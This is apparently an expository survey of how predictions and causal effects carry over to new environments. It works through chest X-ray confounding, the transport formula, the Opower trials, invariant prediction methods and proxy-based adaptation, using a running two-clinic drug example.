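Two later attempts have done somewhat better by using information from outside the table. Zeng and colleagues turned each row into a sentence, had a language model convert it into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for missing columns. They tested this on 7,650 pairs of American states and territories. Among pairs with a clear winner, the new method beat every method that used the plain table 85% of the time when predicting income and 78% when predicting who had moved house, but only 45% when predicting public health insurance. These figures depended on 32 target cases with known outcomes, which the team used to choose the settings. Training on another 32 raised all three percentages.

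Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, studied changes over time, which they attribute to hidden variables such as new policies and replaced equipment. They trained a network on millions of simulated datasets in which the causal links between variables drift, so that it would learn to recognise and extrapolate drift. Its accuracy on later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative. Eight of the 18 test datasets were artificial, which probably favours a network trained on simulations, but it also led on the ten real ones. The method needs records from several earlier periods, so a single file from one clinic would give it no drift to extrapolate.

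### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Medical images don't fit neatly with photographs of dogs. A shadow on a lung may or may not be pneumonia, and a doctor would want to know about fever, blood tests and why somebody ordered the scan. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied what a network does with such images when hospitals differ. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources:

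| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. The much higher rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai can't explain these drops by itself, because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and a pure label shift changes only how common each kind is, not what it looks like.

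When Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both hospitals, its AUC on a mixed test set rose to 0.931. Almost all of the improvement came from comparing images across hospitals rather than from more varied training data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Among pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, it orders 73% correctly because the images come from different hospitals. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program is right half the time. In total, it orders about 0.86 of the pairs correctly, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for this ranking.

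A network could do the same only if it could tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana, where the features that identified the other two hospitals were no help.

To test the explanation, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its home test set. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on the home test set but not at Indiana. This is the strongest part of the study, because the images and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed comparable while the one suspected factor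 changed. However, the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The three sources also labelled their images differently, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing at each.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), warns that one scanner may serve intensive care and another outpatients, so a network could learn to recognise the scanner. The patient's position can give similar clues. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. It did better than a standard network at an outside hospital. But the developers had to know which clue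 to remove and have it on record.

The problem persists in more recent work. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the collection it was developed from and 0.67 on a second collection that ended almost a year later. The two periods overlap for most of 2020, so the passage of time may explain only part of the drop. In 2026 Butler and colleagues still described skin-cancer models that often fail at new clinics because doctors there mark suspicious spots differently. They suggest using image-generating software to paint over the marks before training, or training on images from clinics with different habits. Painting over works for a visible pen mark, but it is harder to do for whatever allowed a network to recognise a hospital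 from almost any of its X-rays.

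## Carrying a measured effect to a new place or time

Forecasts of recovery are wrong at the new clinic because more of its patients are robust. Even an effect measured in a faultless experiment can be wrong there for the same reason. Suppose the old clinic runs a perfect trial, in which everybody follows the instructions and nobody drops out. Recovery is 65% with the drug and 60% without it, and none of the difference is due to confounding.

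### Why a correct result changes

The 5 points average a loss among robust patients and a gain among frail ones, so each clinic's effect depends on how many it has of each:

- Old clinic: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (+20) = +5 points
- New clinic: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (+20) = −7 points

If r is the share of robust patients, the effect is 20 − 30r points, so the drug raises the recovery rate only where fewer than two thirds of patients are robust. If healthier people moved into the old clinic's area, the share there could rise above two thirds, and doctors who relied on the clinic's earlier trial would wrongly expect the drug to raise the recovery rate.

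Frailty is an effect modifier here on any measure of the effect, because the drug helps one group and harms the other. When a drug helps both groups, whether a factor is an effect modifier can depend on the measure. If a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10% at one hospital and from 4% to 2% at another, it halves the risk at both, but it saves ten patients in a hundred at the first and two in a hundred at the second. Applying the halving from the first hospital to the second correctly predicts a 2% death rate, whereas subtracting ten percentage points gives an impossible rate of −6%.

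### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can correct a trial's result for such differences. They use a *selection diagram*, which takes a causal graph that both places share and adds a node S with an arrow to every variable that might be determined differently in the two places. For the clinics, the diagram is the earlier graph of frailty, drug and recovery with one arrow added, S → frailty.

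The missing arrows matter most. Leaving out an arrow from S to recovery means assuming that frail patients respond the same way at both clinics, and that robust patients do too. Adding an arrow from S to drug, to represent different prescribing habits, would change nothing, because the trial assigns the drug by coin toss.

Given this diagram, the new clinic's recovery rate under treatment follows from the *transport formula*, where a star marks the target:

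P*(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), z) × P*(z).

The recovery rates in each group z come from the trial, and the groups' shares come from the target. Weighting the rates by the shares gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% with the drug and 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% without it, so the drug's effect in the target is −7 percentage points.

The formula holds if, for patients in the same group with the same assigned treatment, knowing which clinic they attend would give no further information about their recovery. In the diagram, z must block every path from S to recovery once the arrows into the drug are removed. The variables in z must also come before the treatment, and the trial must have included every kind of patient found in the target. Frailty meets these conditions, but only because the example stipulates that there is no arrow from S to recovery. In practice,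 researchers would have to know or assume that this arrow is absent.

If nobody recorded frailty, we can't sum over it, and the path S → frailty → recovery stays open. The trial's 65% and 60% are consistent with a drug that harms the robust and helps the frail, which would make the effect at the new clinic −7 points, but they are equally consistent with a drug that adds 5 points for everyone, which would make it +5. Ordinary records from the new clinic aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a test for whether trial results from one population and ordinary records from another together determine an effect, and reports a proof that the test is necessary and sufficient. The clinics fail this test when frailty is hidden. Determining the effect would then require a further assumption, such as that the drug adds the same number of points for everyone.

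A recorded stand-in for frailty may not rescue the formula. Say the trial recorded who walks with a stick, and that 80% of frail patients do and 20% of robust ones. The drug then adds 14 points among stick users and takes 4 from the rest. At the new clinic 26% of patients use a stick, so the formula gives

0.26 × 14 + 0.74 × (−4) = +0.7 points,

which has the wrong sign. Most stick users at the old clinic are frail, but most at the new one are robust. A clinic with the old mix of patients that hands out fewer sticks could also have 26%, and there the right answer would still be +5. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a trial in Los Angeles that recorded people's language skills but not their age. If New Yorkers have different skills, that may mean that they differ in age, or only that they learn at a different age. The records look the same either way, but the two explanations call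 for different formulas.

The factor that differs may also come after the action. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of free bed nets against malaria, which do little good if families use them for fishing. For such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim have a version of the formula that weights the results by how people in the target respond to the action. But nobody can observe that response until families there have the nets.

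### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. It runs as follows:

1. Carrying over a past result is worth the trouble only when people can't simply study the target.
2. To justify it, they must know that the past case and the target are alike in the respects that matter causally.
3. Finding this out seems to require knowing how the cause works in the target.
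4. Anyone who knows that has the answer already and doesn't need the past case.

One way out is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Bartha's test for analogies has the same weakness because it rules out only known critical differences.

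The transport formula partly avoids the problem of having to know a drug's effect at the new clinic in order to predict it. Doctors can count the frail patients there without learning what the drug does to them. But they must also assume that these patients respond as frail patients did at the old clinic, and the direct way to check is another trial. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which places can differ: how common a modifying factor is, how strongly and in which direction it changes the effect, and which causes are connected to which outcomes. Reweighting corrects only for differences at the first level. In his example, extra tuition makes ordinary lessons more effective in one population but less effective in another, because classmates there look down on the pupils who need it. Reweighting the first population's results by the share of pupils with extra tuition in the second would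 therefore shift the forecast in the wrong direction.

### Comparing the stages of a mechanism

Steel answers that people can compare the past case and the target at a few well-chosen stages of the mechanism instead of all of them, a method he calls *comparative process tracing*. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer, and giving people aflatoxin in a trial would be unethical.

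Toxicologists therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the remaining poison bound to DNA and caused a typical mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. So in this respect humans resemble rats more than mice.

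Late stages of the mechanism are the most informative to compare. If the poison can cause cancer only through one late stage, any earlier difference that affects the outcome must show up there. Researchers who find that this stage is alike in rats and humans don't need to examine the earlier ones. Steel hopes this removes the need to know the whole mechanism in the target.

Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage that most planners of new programmes lack. People had already been exposed and some had fallen ill, so the researchers were looking for the cause of an effect they could already observe. Where nobody has handed out bed nets, statistics on the later stages contain no evidence of what the nets would do. He suggests asking people how they would use the nets, but admits that they may misjudge this or have reasons to mislead. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013),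 in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, add that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and may not apply outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically.

An intervention can also change the mechanism it relies on. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poor villagers earned more at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, found it better to rent machines than hire labourers, and gave up the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers. A correct account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict its effect.

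Patients of the same kind respond alike at the two clinics, so comparing the stages of the process in them would reveal no difference. The average effect still changes sign because the clinics have different mixes of patients. Process tracing can support the assumption that each group responds the same way at both clinics, but it doesn't replace counting the patients in each group. It also reveals little about the size of an effect. For example, aflatoxin left more traces on DNA in human cells than in rats, which might mean that rats give a lower bound on the danger to people, but Trott notes that the comparison was between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats.

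### One programme, 111 trials

When mechanisms are hard to compare, an alternative is to repeat the trial in many places and hope that the differences average out. The best test of this idea comes from Opower, an American company that mails letters to households on behalf of electricity companies. Each letter compares the household's consumption with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and gives tips for saving energy. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households at 58 companies. These trials are about as favourable a case for the approach as one could hope for, because the treatment was nearly the same everywhere and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

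Allcott tested how well results from the first ten sites, with some 508,000 households, would have predicted those at the other 101. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the later ones, about a quarter less.

Allcott also tried to correct the forecast using recorded features such as electric heating, house size and swimming pools. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones left the forecast 0.41 points too high, about the same as with no correction. A linear adjustment made it worse, at 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved about one point more, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites against 12% at the early ones, so the adjustment raised the forecast when it should have lowered it. Allcott knew only the average features of the later sites, which limited his methods. But his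 forecasts for individual sites were also uncorrelated with the actual results, so the features he had were evidently not the ones that mattered most.

Chance is unlikely to explain the error. The effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten sites picked at random would typically miss by about 0.45 / √10 = 0.14 points, a third of the actual error.

The early sites differed from later ones because of which companies joined first and which customers they started with. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. For-profit companies mostly waited for others' results, and their customers responded less. Companies that ran several trials tended to begin with heavy users of electricity, who had more to save. Allcott thinks very little of the selection between companies was deliberate,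 since at first nobody knew where the letters would work. The company characteristics he could measure explain just under a third of the decline in the effect from earlier to later sites.

So the trials were sound, and the error came from hidden factors that influenced which places ended up in the records. Medicine has the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled, but patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some of those patients.

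### Other programmes

Opower's letters are a single treatment in one country. Vivalt (2020) asked the same question about many kinds of programme, using a large collection of published evaluations (an early account of the project is *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*). She found that effects varied a great deal from study to study. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for the size of the study. This matters because governments often take over a programme after a charity's trial succeeds.

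Some of that variation would appear even if a programme worked equally well everywhere. Vivalt's slides for a 2019 talk, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, list among its causes sampling error and researchers' habit of reporting the analyses that came out well. She also found that accounting for the studies' characteristics reduces the variation appreciably. That is more encouraging than what Allcott found with household features, but explaining differences among finished studies is easier than predicting the result of the next one.

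Knittel and Stolper (2024) examined differences between households in more detail than earlier work on home energy letters, using 15 waves of trials with 902,581 customers of one company, Eversource, whose electricity use they followed from 2013 to 2018. A sample this large makes it possible to estimate how the effect varies with the home and its occupants, as the transport formula requires. But these trials can't show how the effect depends on a factor that is the same for all Eversource customers, such as how far they trust the company. Allcott's results suggest that such factors account for part of the error in predicting the effect in a new place.

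### How much to discount a past effect

These studies give some support to the rule of thumb that a programme will have a smaller effect in new places than in its first ones. For Opower, reducing the early estimate by a quarter would have been about right. Small pilots may need a larger reduction. In the experiment that inspired Opower's letters, researchers hung comparisons with the neighbours on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites. Even the average of all 111 sites is probably too high for the whole country. Allcott's correction for the characteristics of the companies lowers the predicted national savings from $1.80 billion a year to $1.45 billion, another 19%.

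None of these percentages is a constant that applies elsewhere. They depend on who chose the early sites and why, and selection could also make the effect smaller at early sites than at later ones. An organisation keen to test new programmes may already run several good ones, in which case one more would achieve less there than elsewhere. A discount also can't change the sign of an effect, so it can't turn the old clinic's +5 into −7.

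Widening the margin of error is easier to defend than discounting the effect by any particular amount. At a typical Opower site, the trial's own margin was about ±0.35 percentage points. The true effects also varied between sites, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.41 points after removing sampling error. Forecasting one site's effect from another chosen at random would therefore require a margin of about ±1.2 points, more than three times as wide and nearly as large as the average effect of 1.3%. The letters reduced consumption at all 111 sites, so the direction of the effect did carry over, but this is less safe to assume for a treatment that could plausibly harm some people.

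A wide margin of error in a prediction from other sites does not justify relying on weaker local evidence instead. Allcott found that applying trial results from other sites gave smaller errors than estimating the effect from ordinary records at the site itself. A better way to reduce the error is to choose trial sites at random from all the places where a programme might go. In his data, a random selection of sites predicted the overall average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined, until only the last 10 to 30 sites remained to be added. Random selection is difficult because it requires persuading the reluctant places that the early results left out to take part.

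## Learning from several environments: invariant relations and proxies

Differences between Opower's sites made forecasts from the early sites inaccurate for the later ones, but differences between environments can also help prediction. If a link between features and outcome is the same in every recorded environment while other links change, it may well hold in the next environment too. Such a link is called an *invariant relation*. For about ten years, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to build predictors that use only invariant relations, usually by predicting from the causes of the outcome.

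### The argument for using only causes

The argument has three premises:

1. The outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if the causes are more common in some places than in others.
2. The records include all the direct causes.
3. The training environments differ enough to expose misleading links, because those links change from one environment to the next.

The first two premises imply that cases with the same direct causes have the same outcome rate in every environment. A predictor that uses only those causes is therefore equally accurate in every environment on any given kind of case. The third premise means that the training data are enough to find this predictor. For example, if both clinics recorded frailty, the four recovery rates for robust and frail patients with and without the drug would be the same in both files, and a third clinic could use them.

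*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites a stronger result. If the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the predictor that uses only the causes has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor over all shifts that leave this function unchanged. But these include shifts far more extreme than most that occur in practice, and another predictor can be more accurate under milder ones.

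### Invariant causal prediction

Researchers often don't know which features are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed finding them by running the argument backwards:

1. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether cases that match on those features have the same distribution of outcomes in every environment.
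3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Report the features that all the surviving subsets share.

Under the three premises, the true set of direct causes passes, except for a small chance of false rejection that the researcher sets in advance. Any feature that belongs to every surviving subset must then be a direct cause. With frailty on file, the recovery rates at the two clinics are:

| Features | Old clinic | New clinic | Passes |
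|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 77% | No |
| Drug (with / without) | 74% / 42% | 79% / 72% | No |
| Frailty (robust / frail) | 82% / 34% | 82% / 34% | Yes |
| Drug and frailty | 80% / 90% robust, 50% / 30% frail | The same | Yes |

Both surviving subsets contain frailty but only one contains the drug, so the method returns frailty alone. It misses the drug because doctors at both clinics prescribe the same way. More patients from these clinics would not correct this, but adding the clinic where doctors prescribe by coin toss would. At that clinic, 85% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones recover, so the subset containing only frailty no longer survives and the method returns both causes.

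If nobody recorded frailty, only the first two rows of the table remain. Both fail, so the method returns nothing. This at least avoids misleading the doctor, but it leaves the doctor without a prediction.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among columns makes little sense for a photograph, because no single pixel causes anything. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, proposed learning the invariant features from the raw input instead. The predictor has two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a rule w that turns those features into a prediction. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the problem, the computer looks for the Φ and w that minimise

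Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best rule for Φ in every training environment e,

where Rᵉ is the mean error in environment e. A representation that keeps only the drug fails this condition, because the best rule for it differs between the two clinics.

Checking the condition takes a lot of computation, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best rule in each environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the full problem generally infeasible. In practice, developers add a penalty to the average error. The penalty grows with the square of the slope of the error with respect to w in each environment. This slope is zero when w is the best rule in that environment, because small changes to w don't reduce the error there. The main guarantee that the result stays invariant in new environments covers only linear Φ and w, and it requires sufficiently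 diverse training environments.

The condition also allows features that identify the environment. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital from almost any of its X-rays. If Φ keeps whatever identifies the hospital, a single flexible rule can predict a high rate of pneumonia for Mount Sinai images and a low one for NIH images, and be the best rule at both. This rule satisfies the condition, but the part that depends on identifying the hospital is no use at a third hospital. Both methods also require labels showing which environment each case came from, and most of the text used to train language models has no such labels.

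### Which relation should be invariant?

Sometimes the outcome to be predicted causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that when the outcome causes all the features, a predictor restricted to the outcome's causes has no features to use. The distribution of features among cases with the same outcome may then be stable across environments instead.

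Jiang and Veitch split the predictor for such problems into two parts. One uses only features whose link with the outcome is stable, and the other uses those whose link can change. At a new hospital, a developer keeps the first part and refits the second with a few local cases. Training enforces a condition that every correct split meets, but some incorrect splits meet it too, so training can't guarantee a correct split.

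Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, list three kinds of invariance, each suited to a different causal structure:

- The outcome rate is the same in every environment among cases with the same learned features.
- The learned features have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same outcome.
- The learned features have the same distribution in every environment overall.

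Enforcing the wrong invariance can remove information that a prediction needs. For example, signs of pneumonia are far more common in Mount Sinai images than in NIH images, so a network forced to produce features with the same distribution for both would have to discard those signs.

Behnam and Wang's method tries all three structures and shifts weight towards the one that the features can satisfy while still predicting well. The method requires environments that differ in enough ways to tell the structures apart.

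### Plain training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, because earlier comparisons had used different data, networks and ways of choosing settings. DomainBed includes seven datasets that each span several environments, nine algorithms, and three procedures for choosing settings. Average-error training, when carefully implemented, matched or beat the best known results on all the datasets.

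They also argued that an algorithm for new environments is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. For instance, somebody has to decide how heavily to weight an invariance penalty before seeing the outcomes that would show which weight is right.

Behnam and Wang report that their method has the best accuracy so far on three of DomainBed's datasets, which suggests that the tie isn't permanent, though they made the comparison themselves. The benchmark may also favour plain training. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that the shifts in many such benchmarks leave the misleading correlations intact. Ignoring a misleading correlation doesn't improve accuracy if the correlation still holds in the test data.

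In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the argument for causes more directly, on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. According to Reddy and colleagues, the study sorted features into clear causes, arguable causes, consequences of the outcome, and others. The clear causes were chosen cautiously, while the arguable causes included features that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it. Models that used every feature did better than models restricted to either set of causes, both in the environments where they were trained and in new ones.

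### A missing cause breaks the argument

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounding. If a direct cause is missing from the records, the second premise is false, and a change in that cause's distribution can produce concept shift. They recommend that models learn relations specific to each environment and use *proxies*, which are features that don't cause the outcome but carry information about the hidden factor.

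Their theoretical case for the first remedy is a formula for how much a prediction reveals about the outcome, measured in bits. When a hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome, and all the causation between features and outcome runs one way, they claim that

information in the prediction = information in the model's features within environments − information in those features that the prediction leaves unused.

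No term in the formula rewards invariance, so a model should learn whatever predicts well inside each environment. But the proof derives the formula from pairs of inequalities that can both hold only if they are exact equalities. The two clinics are a counterexample. If half of all cases come from each clinic and frailty is hidden, knowing whether a patient got the drug provides 0.048 bits about recovery, while the formula gives 0.041. The error is small here, but the formula doesn't hold in general, so the recommendation needs other support.

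Their simulation, in which a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes the wrong way, provides some support. Three methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimisation, also gave the wrong direction. Adding summaries of each environment's features, such as the mean and the spread, gave the right one. For example, suppose the outcome is y = x − 3m, where m is a hidden level that differs between environments, and the average of x in each environment equals m. Environments with averages of 2, 4 and 6 then have average outcomes of −4, −8 and −12, so a line through those averages falls by 2 for each unit of x, even though y rises by 1 within each environment. A regression that also includes the environment's average of x recovers the equation exactly, because that average equals m. It would fail in a new environment where x was high for some reason other than m.

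In the simulation, a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions further, though a model that used the hidden factor itself was still the most accurate. Reddy and colleagues then tested five methods on real tables from the TableShift benchmark, with Nastl and Hardt's sets of features. Average accuracy in the new environments was:

| Method | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | All features |
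|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based model (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Lowest error in the worst environment (Group DRO) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on unequal errors (VREx) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The two methods in the top rows use average-error training. They did best with every set of features except the neural network's, where they and Group DRO nearly tied. However, these figures average over five random choices of settings, which probably hurts the specialised methods most because their performance depends so much on the weight of their penalties.

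The table is weaker evidence for using non-causal features than the overall result suggests. Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguable causes, many of which may be real causes that the cautious selection left out. Adding all the remaining features raised the tree-based model's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered accuracy for three of the other methods. The results clearly show that omitting possible causes lowers accuracy, but they are little evidence that proxies help.

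Differences between environments can also help measure an effect. Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, assume that a treatment has the same linear effect everywhere while the bias from confounding varies. Suppose the average outcome among patients on dose x is 2x + h(x) at one clinic and 2x + 3h(x) at another, where h is the bias. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the effect and leaves 2h(x). An analyst who includes this difference in a regression can separate the bias from the effect and recover the 2. The method fails if h is a straight line, because the regression then can't distinguish the difference from the dose. It also requires the differences between clinics to determine the whole bias, which the analyst can't verify from the records. It wouldn't suit the original two clinics, where the drug's average effect differs.

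### Working out the hidden mix from a proxy

Suppose that 10% of robust patients and 70% of frail patients use a walking frame, at any clinic. The new clinic doesn't record frailty, but its staff count frames and find that 16% of patients use one. If r is the share of robust patients, then

0.1 × r + 0.7 × (1 − r) = 0.16,

so r = 0.9. Unlike the earlier calculation with walking sticks, this one uses the frames only to estimate how many patients are frail.

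The doctors also need separate recovery rates for robust and frail patients, which the old file lacks. If the file records who uses a frame, they can calculate these rates in the same way. Of every 1,000 patients on the drug in that file, 220 use a frame, which implies that 800 are robust and 200 are frail. Of the 740 who recovered, 134 use a frame, which implies that 640 were robust and 100 were frail. The recovery rate was therefore 80% for robust patients (640 of 800) and 50% for frail patients (100 of 200).

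Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, give the general formula for carrying the old predictions over:

P_new(y | x) ∝ Σ P_old(y | x, u) × P_old(u | x) × P_new(u) / P_old(u),

where the sum runs over the hidden groups u. The last ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for robust patients and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for frail ones. For treated patients, this gives

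(0.8 × 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 79%,

which is the true recovery rate at the new clinic. For untreated patients the formula gives the correct 72%, where the old file would have predicted 42%.

This assumes that frame use is unrelated to treatment and recovery among equally frail patients, and that the 10% and 70% rates are the same at both clinics. If the new clinic gives frames to each group at half those rates, 5% and 35%, then a count of 16% means that only 63% of patients are robust. The drug would then raise the recovery rate by 1 point instead of lowering it by 7.

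A weak proxy also magnifies chance errors. A 3-point error in the count of frames becomes a 5-point error in the share of robust patients, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two rates, 0.6. If the rates were 30% and 40%, the difference would be 0.1 and the same error would become 30 points.

### When nobody knows the proxy's rates

Usually nobody has measured how many frail patients use a frame, because that would require knowing who is frail. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that a second sign of the hidden factor can make up for this. Let it be a weak grip, and suppose that, among equally frail patients, grip, frame and recovery are unrelated once one knows who got the drug. The old clinic's file has these shares of its treated patients:

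| | All treated | Treated and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.74 |
| Uses a frame | 0.22 | 0.134 |
| Has a weak grip | 0.32 | 0.208 |
| Both | 0.128 | 0.0688 |

If all these patients were alike, frames and weak grips would be unrelated, and about 7% (0.22 × 0.32) would have both. Nearly 13% actually have both, which suggests a hidden group in which both are common.

Call the recovery rate in one of two hidden groups λ, and subtract λ times the first column from the second. That group then drops out of every row, because a share λ of its members recovered whatever their grip and whether or not they use a frame. What remains comes from the other group alone. Within that group, frame and grip are unrelated, so "everyone" times "both" must equal "frame" times "grip":

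(0.74 − λ)(0.0688 − 0.128λ) = (0.134 − 0.22λ)(0.208 − 0.32λ).

This is a quadratic equation with the solutions 0.8 and 0.5, the recovery rates of robust and frail patients on the drug. For the overall recovery rate to be 74%, 80% of treated patients must be in the first group, and the frame column then gives frame rates of 10% and 70%. The equation can't show which group is frail, but the predictions are the same however the groups are labelled.

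With more than two groups, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do the same with matrices, whose eigenvalues replace the two solutions. Both the feature and the proxy must have at least as many categories as there are hidden groups, and every group in the target must also occur in the old data. Their general set-up includes a *concept*, a recorded variable that links the features to the outcome within each group. A doctor's summary of an infection could be the concept, and in the calculation above it is the drug. The proxy and the concept are needed only in the old data. At the new clinic, the grip test alone would be enough to estimate the mix, since how often each result occurs there depends on how many patients are frail.

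Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the hidden groups at all. They look for a *bridge function*, which assigns a number to each value of the proxy so that the average of these numbers equals the outcome rate in every recorded subgroup. In the old file, 40% of treated patients with a weak grip use a frame and 65% recover. Of those with a normal grip, 13.5% use a frame and 78.2% recover. So the number for frame users, h₁, and the number for everyone else, h₀, must satisfy

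0.4 × h₁ + 0.6 × h₀ = 0.65 and 0.135 × h₁ + 0.865 × h₀ = 0.782.

The solution is h₁ = 0.35 and h₀ = 0.85. The same calculation for untreated patients gives h₁ = 0 and h₀ = 1. These values give the right totals for any mix of robust and frail patients, although they are not the recovery rates of patients with and without frames. At the new clinic, where 16% of patients have frames, treating everybody gives 0.16 × 0.35 + 0.84 × 0.85 = 77% recovery, and treating nobody gives 84%. The difference of −7 percentage points is correct, even though frailty never appears in the calculation.

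In exchange, this method needs the proxy in both the old and new environments, along with either the concept in both or records from several training environments. With several training environments, each one supplies equations like those from the two grip groups here, and there must be at least as many environments as hidden groups.

When there are only a few hidden groups and the assumptions about the proxy hold, Reddy and colleagues are too pessimistic in arguing that no finite set of proxies can fully resolve the ambiguity that hidden confounding creates. For a hidden factor that varies continuously, Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which a bridge function fits every training environment, however many there are, but fails in a new one. More environments can shrink the error if the relations are smooth enough. In their experiments, adaptation still worked with a continuous factor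 and just two training environments.

### When to drop a proxy

A proxy is useful only while it stays linked to the hidden factor. Zuo and Wang illustrate this with an outcome Y that depends on an observed cause C₂ and a hidden cause C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

X doesn't affect Y, but it carries information about C₁. If both causes and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the best prediction from C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If the measurements of X later become noisier and nobody refits the model, the model with X does worse than the model without it once the variance of the noise in X exceeds 3. A change in the average of C₁, by contrast, makes the proxy more valuable.

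Zuo and Wang's method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, tries to tell these situations apart:

1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled training data.
2. Measure each predictor's error in each training environment.
3. Summarise the features in each environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
4. Learn a rule that picks a predictor from the summary.
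5. In a new environment, summarise the features and apply the rule. No outcomes are necessary.

The rule can only learn to drop a proxy if the proxy broke down in some of the training environments.

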